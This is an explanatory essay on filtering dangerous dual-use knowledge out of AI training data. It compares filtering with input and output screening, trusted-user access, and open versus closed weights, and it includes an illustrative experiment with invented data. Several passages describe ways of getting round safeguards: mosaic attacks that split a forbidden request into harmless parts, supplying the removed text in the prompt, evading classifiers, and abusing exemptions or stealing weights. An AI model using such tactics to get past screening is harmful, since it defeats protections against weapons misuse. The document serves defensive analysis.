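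Companies arguing that a powerful model is safe to release tend to rely on safeguards around the model rather than on gaps in its knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It therefore applied stricter protections, and described making the system harder to jailbreak, detecting successful jailbreaks, and improving the defences over time. These claims are about the whole system, so they can hold even if the model contains a great deal of dangerous knowledge.

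Companies also decide how much uplift is too much. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A model described as "below the threshold" may therefore still give significant uplift, so readers need to know which version of the threshold the company means.

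### A test programme

A developer who wanted to claim more would start by asking the filtered model and an unfiltered one the same questions, each with and without a passage containing the answer. Some questions should require two passages, or include a passage with an error that the model ought to notice. The two models have to match in every respect except the filtering, which for a leading product would mean paying for a second full training run. Most developers would presumably train smaller pairs of models at several sizes and extrapolate from the results, which is a good reason to test the finished product as well.

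Developers should remove adjacent data in steps. The strict filter in the Wikipedia experiment removed three adjacent subjects at once. Removing them one at a time would show which contributed most to the model's remaining knowledge of biology, and what else the model lost with each removal. The adjacent subjects depend on the domain being filtered. When Shilov and colleagues repeated their experiment with military articles as the forget domain, they treated history, biography and transport as adjacent, and the overall pattern was much the same.

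Testers should then ask the closed-book questions again with written reasoning allowed, with a search tool, and with both. If a product has these features switched on, a score measured without them doesn't reflect the product people will use.

To measure inference, the developer can plant clues about invented towns in the training data, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The numbers in this example are invented. A developer makes up 600 towns and gives each a random founding year from 1800 to 1899, so a random guess is right one time in 100. No training document states any of the years. A third of the towns have no clues, a third have five anniversary notices each, and a third have 50 each. Because the number of clues varies by town, the developer can test all three groups with one training run. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 200 for each group.

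| Notices per town | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | With a notice in the prompt | With the founding year in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | – | 198 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 190 | 197 |
| 50 | 4 | 58 | 191 | 198 |

The immediate answers show no clear sign of inference. Guessing would give two correct answers on average, and four or more about one time in seven. A developer who looked only at these answers might claim that the model cannot infer the dates.

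The result is different when the model reasons in writing. With 50 notices per town, it gets 58 answers right, about 55 more than it does without clues. With five notices, it gets nine right, and guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand tests. Deleting nine-tenths of the notices therefore cuts the model's success rate from 29 per cent to 4.5 per cent, which is still better than guessing.

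The last column shows the open-book test, where the number of notices makes no difference. With a notice in the prompt, the model nearly always gets the year right, so it can do the subtraction. Its difficulty in the closed-book test is recalling the notice. A later model with a better memory could recover many more dates from the same filtered corpus, so the developer would need to repeat the test for each new model.

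From these results, the developer could say that the model recovers about 29 per cent of dates that can be derived by one subtraction from 50 retained documents. The developer could not extend that claim to facts that take ten steps to derive, or to a whole subject. Even if the model had scored at the guessing level, with only two of 200 right, its true success rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Testing more towns would narrow that interval, and testing towns whose dates take two, four or ten steps to derive would show where inference begins to fail.

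The developer should also retest an existing model when its tools improve, because a better search tool or a longer context window can change what the system can do even if the weights stay the same. Once people have downloaded a model, a retest comes too late to change the decision to release it, so the original tests need to leave some margin for better tools.

### Open and closed weights

If a company runs a model on its own servers, everything in the context passes through those servers, including text that users paste in and pages that a search tool fetches. The company can screen inputs and outputs, limit which sites the tool reads, and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A filtered model can still use supplied text, but the company may detect that text through screening.

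Anthropic's classifiers do this in real time for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They target a narrow class of harmful content and are not meant to block single, commonly available pieces of information, though they may sometimes do so. An attacker who gets past the screening can extract less from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one, unless the attacker supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar case for filtering closed models, arguing that input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack.

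Whoever downloads an open-weight model chooses the documents and tools it can use. Nobody else sees the conversation, and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the risk then depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, which the developer can't control. The model can use supplied text as well as before, but there may be no second safeguard to catch this use.

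Filtering can still matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because few other protections remain once someone has downloaded the weights. It mainly helps against people who don't have the missing text and can't easily get it. The developer of an open-weight model can reasonably claim to have made knowledge harder to obtain from the weights, but can't promise anything about how people will use the model with their own documents. A company that keeps its weights private can make claims about the whole service if it tests the filter, the screening and the search tool together. Those claims would no longer hold if someone stole the weights.

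### Whether to filter, screen or do both

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers have to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Developers remove knowledge from the weights during training, but users can try to reintroduce it at any time, so developers have to keep suppressing those attempts for as long as the model is in use.

They don't think screening is enough either, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. In what they call a mosaic attack, a user splits a forbidden request into harmless parts. Someone who wants to know when Ostermill was founded could ask what year the summer fair took place and, in another conversation, which anniversary it celebrated. Neither question mentions the founding, but the user can subtract the second answer from the first to get the year.

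A developer could also train the model to treat certain knowledge as off limits. This requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and refusals can give information away. If a model refuses to discuss one recipe out of several, a malicious user learns which one is worth pursuing. This is a reason to prefer a model that lacks the knowledge, since it can't single out a recipe it doesn't recognise as dangerous.

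O'Brien et al. and Shilov et al. regard removal as one layer of protection among several. O'Brien et al. borrow the idea from safety engineering, which often uses redundant safeguards because any one of them may fail. This works well when the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose that screening misses one dangerous request in 50, and that a filtered model can answer one in ten of the requests that get through. If the two failures are unrelated, a user who relies on the model's knowledge succeeds once in 500 attempts. But filtering doesn't hinder a user who supplies the text, so that user has only the screening to get past and succeeds about once in 50 attempts.

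Sceptics go further and argue that a model able to search, read and reason can probably recover the removed knowledge despite the filter, so the developer needs good monitoring anyway. If that monitoring is good enough, the filter adds little protection, while people who want the missing biology for legitimate work still have to do without it.

This argument is reasonable for a closed model with a search tool, but it depends on better monitoring than anyone has yet shown. In a post about making dual-use knowledge removable, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attacker may still get past its refusals and classifiers, and says that controlling the model's knowledge would be more robust. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use subjects, where the developer cares about what users can get from the model rather than what it has learned. They still consider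 filtering the safer option until safeguards added after pretraining improve. The sceptics' argument largely fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor how they are used.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, and suggests that it works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It also notes that filtering a very large corpus is costly, that filters make errors, and that they can damage the rest of the data.

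*Position* adds the political risk that a government could use the same methods to suppress information it dislikes. Few organisations have the computing power and expertise to filter a pretraining corpus, but the resulting gaps are deeper than those made by controls on a finished model. Someone who altered or removed public web pages could also affect models without their developers knowing. This risk is a good reason for developers to disclose what they filter, though full details would also help people who want the dangerous text.

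### Access for trusted users

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text is also useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use documents in a restricted database and let the model search it only for trusted users. A verified vaccine researcher would get answers based on the papers removed from the training data, while everyone else would use the same model without access to those papers. The company could record each search, and it could revoke a person's access or remove a document without retraining the model.

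This only works if the company controls the model's context, so it doesn't suit an open-weight release. It also depends on how well a filtered model handles hard material. The open-book test showed that such models can find an answer in an abstract, but a researcher may need a model that can compare 20 papers and notice their flaws.

Rathi and Radford propose making two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, and infer that a developer, who already has the removed documents, could train the missing content back in at reasonable cost, while doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may not learn knowledge added after pretraining as well as knowledge included from the start.

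Their own method produces both versions from one training run. In the Wikipedia experiment, they reserved a small set of weights in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only those weights. They switched the reserved weights off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them, and trained on the rest normally. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training gives the public version.

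The method also works well when the labels miss some documents, because the missed text still tends to change mainly the reserved weights. The researchers left 20 per cent of the Spanish stories in their bilingual corpus, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The final model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. With a plain filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

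With the standard settings, the full version, which is meant to keep the biology knowledge, retained little of it. Its compute penalty on biology was 85 per cent, while the public version's was 99 per cent, slightly more than with filtering. Looser settings reduced the full version's penalty to 30 per cent but removed less knowledge from the public version, whose penalty fell to 88 per cent. The researchers describe these results as early findings. They also expect the public version to recover knowledge from supplied text as readily as a filtered model does.

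*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a related method called GRAM on models with up to 5 billion weights. On realistic dual-use subjects, GRAM kept and removed capabilities about as well as filtering the data or training a filtered model further on one dual-use subject at a time. When only part of the data had labels, GRAM removed capabilities far better than either of these methods. Anthropic explains the motive for this kind of work by calling filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities.

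Any arrangement for trusted users gives attackers a new target. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic lists abuse of trusted users' exemptions and theft of model weights among the ways someone might get sustained help from its models, though it considers both unlikely. Theft is a bigger problem with paired models, because the full version's weights contain the dangerous knowledge. If that knowledge is in a separate database, someone who steals only the weights gets the filtered model and still has to find the documents.
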